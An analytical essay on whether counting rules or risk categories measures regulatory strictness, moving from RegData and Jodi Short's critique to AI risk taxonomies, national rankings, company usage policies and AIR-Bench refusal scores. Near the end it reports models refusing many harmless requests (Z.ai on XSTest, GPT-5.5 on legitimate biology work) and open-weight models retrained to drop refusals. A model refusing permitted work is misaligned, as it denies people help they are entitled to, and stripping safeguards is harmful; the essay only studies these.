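Earlier researchers counted pages, and Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin argue convincingly against this. A page may hold dense requirements or a map. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, also includes proposals, meeting notices and sometimes hundreds of blank pages. Its annual page count can't fall below zero, so it can't show a net reduction in regulation. The Mercatus Center's *A Numerical Database on Industry-specific Regulations for All U.S. Industries* compares the new approach to *Moneyball*, the story of a baseball manager who used better statistics to build a better team.

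It is less clear that counting restrictions improves on counting words. The two counts have a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96, depending on how finely one divides the code, and Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin call the superiority of their measure "an open empirical question". The correlation is weak evidence that either measure is valid because, as Jacobs and Wallach warn, agreement with a measure that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security.

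Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin also looked for outside evidence. They first checked whether their scores rise over time in most industries, as economists generally believe regulation does. Depending on how they divided the economy, between 77% and 94% of industries had a higher score in 2012 than in 1997. They admit that this is a weak test, because the number of computers in an industry would pass it too.

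A harder test is whether the score falls when a government deregulates. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and railways and trucking in 1980, and the regulations of the two agencies it mainly targeted got shorter afterwards. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin measured this in pages because they didn't yet have machine-readable text from before 1997. The result is evidence that the length of regulations can track deregulation, but it doesn't directly test counting "shall" and "must".

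Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin then compared RegData with an existing classification that sorts industries into three levels of regulation, and could match 43 industries. On average, industries in the top two levels had higher RegData scores than those in the lowest, which is encouraging, but "heavily regulated" industries scored below "medium" ones. They put little weight on this comparison because it involved few industries and many judgement calls, and because they couldn't find out how the classification had been made.

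Some of the individual scores are very hard to believe. Aerospace manufacturing gets 18 and banking gets 73, while textile mills get 15,000. The program searches for words from each industry's official name, which for banking is "credit intermediation", and regulations about banks rarely use that term. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin point out this flaw, and later versions use a different method. In a 2017 ranking by QuantGov, the project that now produces the data, credit intermediation has 64,249 restrictions and is the third most regulated industry in the country. Most of this nearly 900-fold increase must come from the change in method, because new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis can't account for an increase that large.

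The same program now covers other countries. *Census of Regulatory Restrictions* (Ampaabeng, McLaughlin and Powers, 2022) finds 1,078,213 restrictions in US federal regulations in 2019, 233,400 in Australia's and 87,525 in Canada's. Australia has the most per person, but I don't know of a good reason to divide by population, since a speed limit doesn't get weaker when more people move to a country. The totals also leave out states and provinces, which do much of the regulating in all three countries. Manitoba's own inventory, which includes forms and guidance, started at 962,586 requirements, eleven times the number of restrictions found in Canada's federal regulations.

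### Jodi Short's critique

In 2017, President Trump ordered federal agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. The law professor Jodi Short responded with *The Trouble with Counting*, a 2018 article on the research behind such policies. She argues that studies which count regulations are "irrational and empirically unsound" and can't justify the order. *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes her article and lists nine things the counts leave out. Short disputes the claim that counts measure costs to business, but most of the nine are also components of strictness.

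A count leaves out several facts about the conduct a regulation covers. One regulation sets criteria for the very few people who claim a reward for reporting the unlawful handling of nuclear materials, and its requirements count the same as workplace safety requirements that apply to millions of workplaces. Many regulations bind the government instead of companies, for example by requiring an agency to give people a fair hearing. Others apply only to those who want something from the government, such as a lease to drill for oil in federal waters.

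The level of care a requirement demands varies just as much. For a mine operator, putting the right telephone number on a form counts as one requirement, and so does maintaining an elaborate safety procedure.

Exceptions cause a worse problem, because they can raise the count while reducing the burden. A regulation may contain a long passage that releases some firms from a duty or offers them an easier way to comply, and a program will add the restrictive words in that passage to its count. Some regulations include questions such as "Must I do X?", and the program counts the "must" even when the answer is no.

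Short observes that agencies enforce some regulations vigorously and many others not at all. Many regulations also repeat the wording of the statute that authorises them. These add no legal duty, and repealing them would leave the statutory duty in place.

The remaining item on Short's list is that companies can benefit from their own regulation. For example, they can raise money more cheaply in countries that enforce securities law well. This is a good reason not to treat a count as a measure of net cost, but it doesn't bear on strictness, because a law can constrain a company severely and still leave it better off. The list has no separate entry for the size of sanctions, which RegData also leaves out.

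Short concludes that the counts are inflated and that they add together things too different to compare. The summary calls them "unreliable" for the second reason, but in measurement terms this is an objection to their validity. RegData is very reliable, since anyone who runs the same program on the same text will get the same number.

Most of these objections, including those about differences in coverage, demands and enforcement, also apply to counts of AI risk categories. The grammatical errors largely disappear, because a human reader who codes an AI law won't mistake "Must I do X?" for a duty.

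Jones and McLaughlin offer the best defence of counting, which is that it is practical. They concede that text counts "do not directly estimate costs", but cost estimates are slow, expensive and sensitive to assumptions. The Trump order used a cost measure, so it applied to only about 1% of regulations each year. British Columbia counted requirements, set a target, and reduced the number from 330,812 in 2001 to 167,635 in 2020.

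This is a reasonable argument for counting as a management tool within one government, but it doesn't show how much less strict British Columbia has become. A disproportionate share of the early cuts came from guidance documents, probably because, as Jones and McLaughlin say, it is easier to simplify a form than to change a statute. Officials who have to meet a numerical target have good reason to start with requirements that hardly matter. Jones and McLaughlin still write that the province has reduced its "burden" by close to 50%, which they should not have inferred given their caveat about costs.

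### Comparing word counts with compliance costs

A more direct test of RegData is to compare it with what companies spend on obeying the law. Simkovic and Zhang (2019), in *Measuring Regulation*, estimate this spending for more than 270 American industries. They use a government database of the tasks in each occupation to identify those related to regulation, such as checking that goods meet legal requirements. They then use the importance of those tasks and the wages of the people who do them to calculate the share of an industry's labour costs that goes on compliance. If an industry has one worker who earns 20 dollars an hour and does none of these tasks, and another who earns 40 dollars an hour and spends a quarter of their time on them, the share is 10 dollars out of 60, or about 17%.

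Overall, RegData's scores are positively correlated with the compliance shares, both across industries and within industries over time. A count of restrictive words therefore contains some information about regulatory burdens.

The results are more mixed when Simkovic and Zhang examine particular legal changes. In 2005, Congress exempted oil and gas producers from several environmental requirements. Over the next three years, the industry's spending on compliance labour fell by 56 million dollars, while spending in related industries rose by 40 million. But RegData showed an increase in regulation for oil and gas. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the government tightened the rules, and the industry's spending on compliance labour rose by 212 million dollars in four years. RegData's measure of regulation for the industry also rose, but not distinguishably more than for related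 industries.

The pattern is similar for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the crisis. Both measures rose more for finance than for real estate. Within finance, however, RegData rose steeply for insurance companies, which the Act hardly affected in practice. Simkovic and Zhang suggest that this may be because the text still contained provisions that courts had overturned or regulators had abandoned. Trebbi and Zhang also cite a 2009 law that restricted credit card fees. Card issuers' compliance spending rose sharply compared with that of similar lenders, but RegData showed no comparable effect.

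These researchers were promoting a rival measure and chose the cases themselves, so the cases don't show how often RegData is wrong. They do show that it can point in the wrong direction, even within one country where agencies draft regulations in much the same style. AI laws and policies from different countries and companies have much less in common.

Trebbi and Zhang also find large differences between businesses under similar rules. The average firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance work, but the share peaks in establishments with around 500 employees. They estimate that legal requirements explain more of this pattern than differences in enforcement do, although their estimates for enforcement are less precise. This suggests that what the rules require matters a good deal. But even detailed industry categories account for only about 36% of the variation between establishments,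 so a single score for an industry misses most of that variation.

Compliance spending isn't the same as strictness either. The measure covers labour, so it may miss a law that makes factories buy expensive filters. It may also miss outright bans, as Simkovic and Zhang acknowledge with the example of tobacco advertising on television. A company that has to abandon a product doesn't need to employ anyone to keep it within the rules.

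## How splitting and merging categories changes the ranking of jurisdictions

Counting risk categories, unlike counting uses of the word "shall", requires someone to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. Different decisions can change how the same jurisdictions rank.

### One ban counted three ways

Suppose country A forbids employers to use AI to discriminate in hiring, pay or dismissal because of a person's sex, race, religion or age. The ban covers three kinds of act and four protected characteristics. It can count as one category (discrimination), as 3 + 4 = 7 categories if the acts and characteristics are counted separately, or as 3 × 4 = 12 if every pairing is counted, such as unequal pay because of religion. In general, a ban covering *m* kinds of act and *n* protected characteristics can count as 1, *m + n* or *m × n* categories. The employer's legal duty is the same under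 all three counts.

Multiplying can capture a real change in what a law forbids. If the legislature adds disability to the list of groups, employers have to avoid three more things, and the multiplied total rises from 12 to 15. Counting discrimination as one category would show no change. But multiplying only captures what the drafters spell out. If they replaced the list of groups with "on any ground", the law would forbid more, but the total would drop to 3.

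Suppose country B forbids employers to use AI for "discrimination contrary to the Equality Act", an older statute that covers the same three acts and four groups. B's AI law also forbids fraud, defamation, stalking, forgery and blackmail, so B forbids everything that A forbids and five other things.

| How the reader counts | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| One category per ban | 1 | 6 |
| Acts plus groups | 7 | 6 |
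| Acts times groups | 12 | 6 |

Adding or multiplying puts A ahead, and the only reason is that A's drafters wrote out a list that B's drafters referred to.

### Multiplication in the AIR taxonomy

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* has 314 categories at its lowest level, and 132 of them cover discrimination and privacy because it multiplies two lists together for each of these topics. The complete list in *AIR-Bench 2024* shows the factors. Discrimination has 60 categories, from three activities (discrimination in employment, benefits or services; characterising people's identity; and classifying individuals) multiplied by 20 characteristics. Privacy has 72, from eight violations, ranging from unauthorised collection to attacks on the model itself, multiplied by nine types of data, such as health data and financial records. Together with five categories for other rights and eight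 for crime, these make up the 145 that *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* reports for legal and rights-related risks.

The 182 categories outside discrimination and privacy stay the same under any convention, so it is easy to recompute the total.

| How to count the two topics | Discrimination | Privacy | Whole taxonomy | Share of the two topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category each | 1 | 1 | 184 | 1% |
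| Adding the factors | 23 | 17 | 222 | 18% |
| Multiplying the factors, as the researchers did | 60 | 72 | 314 | 42% |

Switching from multiplication to addition removes 92 categories, or 29% of the taxonomy, without removing a single risk.

The researchers didn't multiply acts by groups in every category. Hate speech covers three acts ("inciting/promoting/expressing hatred") and a list of 20 groups almost identical to the one for discrimination, but they counted it as 20 categories. If they had multiplied as they did for discrimination, they would have counted 60, and the taxonomy would have 354 categories.

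The researchers have a good reason to pair each privacy violation with each type of data, because the pairs can help a company think of things to test. They acknowledge that firms typically don't try to mitigate each of the 72 resulting privacy risks separately. The pairing justifies 72 topics for test questions, but not 72 points for privacy in a comparison of laws where harm to children gets seven and self-harm gets three.

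The choice of level also changes each subject's share of the categories. At the third level, content safety (violence, hate, sexual material and similar topics) makes up 17 of the 45 categories, or 38%, and legal and rights-related risks make up 8, or 18%. At the fourth level, content safety falls to 25% and legal and rights-related risks rise to 46%. Counting at the fourth level instead of the third would therefore tend to help a government that mostly protects privacy and equality rank higher relative to one that mostly regulates what chatbots may produce.

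Some of the third-level categories are also hard to separate. "Discriminatory activities" and "protected characteristics" count as two categories, though discrimination requires both an act and a characteristic. The researchers split privacy in the same way, into violations and types of data. Merging each pair would reduce the 45 categories to 43.

Political risks are also divided unevenly. "Disrupting social order", a category that only Chinese documents mention, has twelve subdivisions, including separate ones for inciting unlawful assemblies, associations, processions and demonstrations. "Deterring democratic participation", which the researchers associate more with European and American approaches, has four, such as discouraging voting. A country that fully covered the first category would tie with one that fully covered the second in a count of third-level categories, but would lead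 12 to 4 in a count of fourth-level categories.

The researchers don't give fourth-level totals for governments, and a reader who tried to calculate them would face the choice between A and B again. They describe the Chinese texts as the most detailed, so China would probably lead if documents got credit only for what they name. But the GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person and covers nearly everything an organisation can do with it. A generous reader could credit the EU with most of the 72 privacy categories based on that law alone, which might well put the EU first.

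### Eight comparisons of the same three jurisdictions

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives two category counts for each jurisdiction, even at the third level, where the researchers compare governments. The EU has 23 categories when recitals and the GDPR are included, and 7 when only the AI Act's mandatory requirements are counted. The United States has 20 in a caption and 16 in the main text. China has 23 across five documents and 20 in the interim measures on generative AI alone.

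Taking one figure for each jurisdiction gives eight possible comparisons.

| EU | United States | China | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 20 | 23 | EU and China tie, then US |
| 23 | 16 | 23 | EU and China tie, then US |
| 23 | 20 | 20 | EU, then US and China tie |
| 23 | 16 | 20 | EU, China, US |
| 7 | 20 | 23 | China, US, EU |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | China, US, EU |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | US and China tie, then EU |
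| 7 | 16 | 20 | China, US, EU |

These eight comparisons produce five different orders. The EU is first or joint first whenever its total is 23, and last whenever its total is 7, so changing the total from 23 to 7 always reverses its position relative to the United States. The same change moves China from level with or behind the EU to well ahead of it. The only stable result is that China never ranks below the United States, although its lead ranges from zero to seven categories.

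The bottom four rows are less fair comparisons because they apply a test of legal force only to the EU. The American order was largely voluntary, so the same test would reduce its total too. According to *AIR-Bench 2024*, the order prohibits child sexual abuse material but treats automated decisions and weapons as areas that may need further guidelines or legislation. Neither paper gives a total of mandatory categories for the United States or China, so the comparison most relevant to strictness is missing.

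The EU's count of 7 is also too low for binding EU law as a whole, because it leaves out the GDPR. The researchers link the GDPR to five third-level categories, which cover discrimination, private data and automated decisions. Automated decisions are already among the AI Act's high-risk categories, so adding the other four would give the EU at most 11, still below either American figure.

The top four rows include recitals and voluntary provisions, so they compare what the documents mention, regardless of legal force. They also compare two European laws with one American order and either one or five Chinese documents. When a government spreads its rules over several texts, its category count depends on how many of those texts the researcher collects.

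Of the two American figures, 20 is probably the intended one, since *AIR-Bench 2024* repeats it. The main text, which gives 16, omits manipulation, fundamental rights and criminal activities from its list of second-level groups that the order covers. But the researchers' list of categories shared by all three jurisdictions includes one from each of those groups. The 16 may be left over from an earlier round of coding.

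The list of shared categories has a similar problem. The researchers announce seven categories that the EU, the United States and China have in common, and then name ten. Sorted by their second-level groups, the ten are:

- operational misuse: automated decisions, systems that operate unsafely on their own, and professional advice
- privacy: kinds of violation, and kinds of sensitive data
- discrimination: discriminatory activities
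- economic harm: unfair market practices
- manipulation: misrepresentation
- fundamental rights: violations of specific rights
- crime: other unlawful activities

Merging the two privacy categories would leave nine. There are seven groups, so someone may have counted groups but listed categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* also reports seven shared categories but names six. Two of the six each combine two numbered categories, so the list covers eight numbered categories in all. It has no entry for unfair market practices, specific types of rights or other unlawful activities.

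These slips do little harm to a project meant to build a vocabulary, but they matter more for a ranking, because the reported gap between the EU and the United States is also three categories.

### Drafters, taxonomies and coders

Two jurisdictions can demand the same conduct and still get different totals. One reason is that one text may divide harms more finely than the other, as with countries A and B. Four categories in the AIR taxonomy come from the American order's sentence about workers. If the drafters had written only that employers should not use AI in ways that harm workers, the sentence would have covered the same four harms, and probably others, under a single name.

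A taxonomy's granularity can create a gap between two jurisdictions' counts even if their regulations are equally detailed. Suppose one country protects nine types of personal data against disclosure and another forbids nine kinds of crime. A taxonomy with nine categories for data and one for crime will put the first country far ahead, while one with the opposite split will put it far behind. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk now exist. Researchers cannot always convert one into another by splitting and merging categories. For example, the framework from TC260, a Chinese technical standards committee, sorts risks by their source, whereas many others sort them by the harm they cause.

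The coder's decisions are the third source of spurious differences. By itself, the decision to count recitals accounts for much of the gap between 23 and 7. Many other decisions are about whether a provision fits a category. The AI Act addresses systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The researchers put this under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", whose subdivisions are negative stereotyping, racism and sexism. This is a strange place for it, because a company can exploit an old person's confusion without expressing any belief about old people. The researchers describe the EU's approach to this category as unique and contrast it with American and Chinese regulations. A coder who had filed the provision under manipulation or discrimination might not have found anything unique.

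*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* treats the disempowerment of workers as a risk that only the American order covers. But *AIR-Bench 2024*, which uses the same taxonomy and has several of the same authors, describes it as prohibited under both the American order and the EU's AI Act. If that is right and the EU's 23 categories don't already include this risk, the EU's total rises to 24 and no longer ties with China's.

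Near matches give coders even more discretion. Eticas, an AI auditing firm, compared one risk, the leakage of personal information, with seven outside frameworks. It rated four as exact matches, including the AIR taxonomy and the MIT risk repository, and two as close matches. It rated the AI Act as only a narrow match, based on a provision on attacks against confidentiality. A coder who requires an exact match could reasonably mark this risk as absent from the Act, while a more lenient coder could reasonably mark it as present.

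### Building a taxonomy from the texts it scores

A taxonomy that comes from the documents under comparison gives an advantage to whoever drafts in the most detail. Its categories exist because some document names them, so a document's coverage is:

*coverage = risks that the document names / risks that any document in the sample names*

Suppose two laws name ten and eight risks, with twelve different risks between them. In a taxonomy of those twelve risks, the first law covers 83% of the categories and the second covers 67%. A researcher then adds a third law, which names 30 risks, 20 of them new. The taxonomy grows to 32 categories, most of which were added because of the third law, and that law covers 94% of them. The first two laws' coverage falls to 31% and 25%, although nobody has amended either one.

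This happens in the AIR taxonomy whenever a category comes from only one jurisdiction. The taxonomy has twelve subdivisions of "disrupting social order" because the sample includes Chinese documents, and four about workers because it includes the American order. Grouping each set into a single third-level category weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because that category wouldn't exist either if the researchers had left those documents out.

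The same method omits any risk that none of the drafters named. The AIR taxonomy, unlike the MIT repository, has no category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. A very strict law devoted entirely to that risk could therefore score close to zero.

### What fine categories are good for

The best argument for fine taxonomies is that broad labels hide disagreements. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* makes this argument, noting that two policies may appear to agree at the second level of its taxonomy but have little in common at the fourth. It adds that many taxonomies of AI risk have fewer than 50 categories and would benefit from more depth.

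A shared category can hide important differences between jurisdictions. "Political usage", for example, is a single second-level category that includes both discouraging people from voting and inciting them to demonstrate unlawfully. Forbidding the first protects political participation, while forbidding the second may restrict it. All three jurisdictions also share the category "violating specific types of rights", but only the Chinese measures specify damage to dignity, honour and reputation.

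Fine categories also help people who test models, because an average can hide a weakness that a company would want to fix. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, refused an average of 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90% of the requests concerning social scoring, profiling and insurance, but fewer than 20% of those concerning housing and employment.

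In all these cases, readers learn from comparing individual entries, and adding the entries up would lose that information. The argument therefore supports writing long taxonomies but not counting their entries. The comparison also has to use categories that the taxonomy contains. The researchers report that the three jurisdictions overlap in detail on automated decisions, because all three specify algorithmic bias, a lack of human oversight and erroneous decisions. But the fourth-level categories under that heading are mostly areas such as credit, policing and housing, so readers can't check the claim against the list.

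Researchers can improve the count by applying one fixed taxonomy to every text, so that a wordy drafter no longer gets extra points for synonyms. *AIR-Bench 2024* did this with two sets of safety tests, HEx-PHI and HarmBench, by mapping them onto its 45 third-level categories. HEx-PHI's own 11 categories covered 23 of these and HarmBench's 7 covered 12, because broad labels received credit for the narrower risks they contained. A reader who did the same for country B, and looked up the Equality Act, would give it all twelve pairings and five other categories. B would then correctly rank above A, by 17 to 12.

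But the improvement depends on the reader looking up the Equality Act, which a fixed taxonomy can't ensure. It also can't settle which documents and provisions to include. All eight comparisons of the EU, the United States and China use the same taxonomy at the same level, yet they produce five different rankings. A wordy drafter also regains some of the advantage if good coverage requires several sentences, as in the scoring system that *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* uses.

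The MIT repository can be used to test how much variation remains under a fixed taxonomy. Its researchers checked 43 existing classifications of AI risk, from journals, preprints and industry reports, against the same 23 categories. (The repository has since added a 24th, for risks from interactions between AI systems.) According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the classifications mentioned 34% of the categories on average, or about eight. Nearly a quarter mentioned less than 20%, or at most four, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%, or about 16.

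Coverage varied at least fourfold among documents that impose no legal duties, so strictness can't explain any of this variation. Some of it must reflect differences in subject, since a researcher who writes about misinformation has no reason to discuss environmental harm, and some may come from drafting and coding. The low average also matters when reading a law's score, because these classifications were meant to list the risks of AI and typically mentioned a third of the categories. A law that mentions a third of them covers about as many as the specialists did, even though the legislature may not have intended to write a list at all.

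## What category counts say about AI companies

It is difficult to observe how much a law constrains people, but anyone can test whether a company's model refuses requests that the company's policy forbids. Researchers can therefore compare the number of risk categories in a company's policy with how its model behaves.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* scored 13 sets of acceptable use policies from nine developers, as they stood in early 2024, against its 45 third-level categories. In each category, a policy got one point for naming a specific risk, or half a point for mentioning the subject without elaborating. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had the widest coverage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI, a company known for its image generators, also had coverage above 70%.

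The half-point rule rewards policies for giving examples. Harassment has eleven subdivisions in the taxonomy, including threats and bullying. A policy that forbids "harassment" gets half a point, while one that forbids "harassment, including threats" gets a full point. A company could ban a user for making threats under either policy.

A company can prohibit conduct without naming it as a category in its policy. Baidu's user agreement does not mention child sexual abuse material, which nearly every other policy in the sample names. But like all the other policies, it covers "other unlawful/criminal activities", so the omission clearly doesn't mean that Baidu allows its customers to produce such material.

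Even whether Anthropic's policy reaches the 70% threshold depends on how one counts the categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* maps the policy to 31 of 45 categories, or 69%. It also treats two closely related pairs of categories as one each, which reduces the total to 43 and raises the share to 72%.

### Which policies get a score

The researchers left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI as too general, so these companies have no score. 01.AI's licence for its Yi models, for example, prohibits relatively few kinds of use. These policies would presumably have ranked near the bottom.

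Of the companies in the sample, Mistral, a French developer, comes closest to having a short, general policy. Its terms broadly banned illegal content but had no specific prohibitions in any of the 14 categories of societal risk, so it couldn't have scored more than 31 out of 45, or 69%. But those categories include fraud and defamation, which are illegal in France, so Mistral's ban already applied to them.

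Part of Mistral's low score reflects a real difference. The societal risks also include political persuasion, which covers lobbying. Lobbying is usually legal, so a ban on illegal content doesn't stop customers from using a model for it. OpenAI's policy did restrict political persuasion. To find out how much more permissive Mistral was, a reader would have to sort the risks in the 14 categories by whether the law already covers them.

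DeepSeek's score depends on which document is counted. The company ranks first on the terms for its online platform, but the licence for its downloadable model covers only ten or eleven of the 45 categories, just under a quarter: one of the six system and operational risks in detail, five of the 17 content risks, two or three of the societal risks and two of the eight legal risks.

Unlike DeepSeek's, Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models is more detailed than the terms for its own Meta AI service, while Google uses much the same language for both kinds of product. A company can do little about people who have downloaded its model, so Meta's longer list is harder to enforce than DeepSeek's, which is in its service terms.

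A current comparison would also have to choose which documents to code. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for advertising, merchants, financial services and a ChatGPT wallet, in addition to the general usage policies. A researcher who codes only the usage policies may miss restrictions in the other terms.

### OpenAI's policies from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024. The 2023 version covered all six system and operational risks and named many specific dangers within them. The 2024 version mentioned the security of computer systems only briefly. It also dropped two categories, "depicting violence" and "military and warfare", and described some kinds of fraud in less detail, but it went into more detail about political manipulation, interference with democracy, misrepresentation and defamation.

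*AIR-Bench 2024* maps the old version of OpenAI's policy to 31 categories and the new one to 32. Someone who saw only these totals would think the policy had hardly changed, or had become slightly stricter.

The half-point rule doesn't solve this problem, because it can penalise a change in wording more than the removal of a ban. Three of the 45 categories concern computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A policy that replaces specific examples in all three with a general reference to security loses 1.5 points, even though it still forbids customers from attacking computers. Dropping a ban on military use lowers the score by one point at most.

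Dropping the military category probably made the policy less strict, since it removed an explicit restriction on a whole class of customers. Shortening the passage on security probably didn't. The new material on elections made the policy stricter for political campaigns. Whether OpenAI's policy became stricter overall depends on how much weight one gives each change, and the totals of 31 and 32 don't provide those weights.

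OpenAI has since rewritten the policy again as *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, 2025. The first line of its short list of prohibitions under "Protect people" forbids "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". In the AIR taxonomy, threats and intimidation are fourth-level categories, harassment is a third-level category that contains both, and defamation is a second-level group. A reader could count the line as one, two, three or four risks.

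The same list forbids non-consensual intimate content. In the 2024 comparison, only Stability AI's policy covered non-consensual nudity, so OpenAI would now gain a point there. The list also forbids "illicit activities, goods, or services", a five-word phrase that covers a great deal of conduct.

A policy can name fewer things but cover more, as OpenAI's rule on professional advice shows. In early 2024, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. The 2025 version, as the blog Practice Source quotes it, covers any tailored advice "that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. The number of named fields fell from three to two, but the rule now applies to every profession that needs a licence. It may also be narrower in one respect, because some financial advice doesn't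 require one. Practice Source presents the rule as a clear addition, but most of it was already in the 2024 version.

### Comparing policies with refusals

*AIR-Bench 2024* turned the taxonomy into a test of model behaviour. For each of the 314 fourth-level categories, language models drafted five to ten risky requests, which human experts revised. Adding versions in unusual dialects and versions that appealed to an authority brought the total to 5,694 prompts. One prompt describes a bank customer's finances and asks the model to decide whether he should get a loan.

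The researchers sent the prompts to 22 models from ten organisations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each answer 0 if any part of it helped with the request, 0.5 if it was ambiguous and 1 if it was a refusal. The refusal rate is the share of answers that got a 1. To check the grading, five of the researchers scored 1,716 answers themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.86 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement.

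Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from Anthropic, had the highest refusal rate, at 89%. DBRX Instruct, from the software company Databricks, had the lowest, at 15%. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's policies covered only two or three of the societal risks, and the company was not among the four with the widest coverage, yet its model refused more than any from OpenAI or DeepSeek. (Google's safety filter sometimes blocked a request before the model answered, and the researchers counted those cases as refusals.)

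The most direct comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI, because their policies list almost the same number of risk categories. The researchers tested each company's models on the risks named in its own policies. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of Anthropic's 31 categories. The newest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused an average of less than 40% of requests across OpenAI's categories.

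Older versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused more than 60%. *AIR-Bench 2024* links the decline to the new usage policy, and notes that the two latest versions refused fewer than 10% of requests about military matters, which the new policy no longer mentioned. But one of those versions came out in November 2023, two months before the policy changed. The model's behavior may have led to the policy change, or a decision inside the company may have led to both. Either way, the refusal rate fell by more than 20 percentage points while the number of categories rose by one.

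These models are now old. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that developers publish few results on benchmarks of this kind, so newer scores have to come mainly from outside testers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives AIR-Bench scores for eight developers as of November 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives newer ones from May 2026. A score of 1 would mean that a model appropriately refused every request.

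| Developer | Policy coverage in early 2024 | AIR-Bench, November 2025 | AIR-Bench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Highest | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Anthropic | Over 70% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | Over 70% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Google | Below the top four | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Meta | Below the top four | 0.71 | No score |
| Mistral | Below the top four | No score | 0.40 |
| Alibaba | Left out as too general | 0.79 | 0.86 |
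| xAI | Not in the sample | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Z.ai | Not in the sample | 0.55 | 0.94 |

Mistral is the best evidence for counting. It had a short list of prohibitions, and its model had by far the lowest score in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also fit the pattern, with long lists and high scores.

DeepSeek and Alibaba don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek had the longest list of all, but in November 2025 its model scored about half as high as OpenAI's. Alibaba's policy was too general for the researchers to use, yet its model scored 0.79 that month, slightly above the average of 0.77 for DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 its score had caught up with Anthropic's. Microsoft, which was also excluded, may be a similar case. LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 0.88 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, but it lists no other model, so the test conditions may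 have been different.

The table compares old policies with new models, and companies may have changed their policies since. It also includes too few companies for a meaningful correlation. Still, if a company with one of the most general policies can match Anthropic on refusals, a policy's length can't be a reliable guide to them.

The refusal scores depend less than the policy counts do on how finely the taxonomy divides risks. In the November 2025 results, each developer's total is the simple average of its scores in the taxonomy's four broadest areas, so the 38 categories of system and operational risk together count as much as the 145 categories of legal risk. Weighting each area by its number of categories instead leaves all eight developers in the same order, although OpenAI's lead over Anthropic nearly disappears.

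The 2026 figures need more caution. Google's total is 0.77, but its four area scores are all between 0.81 and 0.85, and an average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. Mistral's area scores also suggest that its total should be below 0.40, though it would come last either way.

### When refusals mislead

A model can get a high score on AIR-Bench by refusing too much, because all the prompts are risky. A model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the highest score in May 2026, at 0.94, but came sixth out of eight on a second benchmark, HELM Safety. One part of HELM Safety, XSTest, checks whether models can be helpful as well as harmless. Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on XSTest, while every other model scored at least 0.75, which suggests that Z.ai's model refused many harmless requests.

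*RefusalBench* (2026) found the same problem with biological research. Three models refused more than half of the requests that its researchers wrote to be legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless requests but only 51.9% of borderline ones. If a higher refusal rate meant a stricter policy against dangerous biology, GPT-5.5 should have refused the borderline requests more often.

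The choice of benchmark also affects how far apart companies appear to be. On AIR-Bench in November 2025, scores for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI ranged from 0.40 to 0.93. On HELM Safety, which the Future of Life Institute reported at the same time, their scores ranged only from 0.84 to 0.98. The companies ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, except that Google and Meta tied on HELM Safety.

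Answering a request does not always breach the company's policy either. The Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine, and the researchers saw this as a gap between the models and Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI's rule, for example, allows such advice when a professional is involved. Refusing all such requests would enforce a stricter rule than the one in the contract. The researchers acknowledge that their test treats the model as the whole system, whereas a real product may include human oversight or other checks.

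A refusal may also be easy to get around. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of their most capable models. The Future of Life Institute found no safeguards to stop people from retraining these models to comply with dangerous requests. Z.ai's 0.94 therefore describes the model as released, and someone who wants to misuse the model can retrain it.

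### How companies enforce their policies

A usage policy binds customers because they can lose access for breaking it. Under the October 2025 policy, OpenAI may cut off or otherwise penalise people who break its rules or get around its safeguards, and they can appeal. It may also withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". This clause doesn't specify a risk, so it doesn't raise the category count, but it lets OpenAI act against conduct that the policy doesn't list.

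In practice, it matters whether a company notices a violation and what it does next. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 in which a group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state, banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

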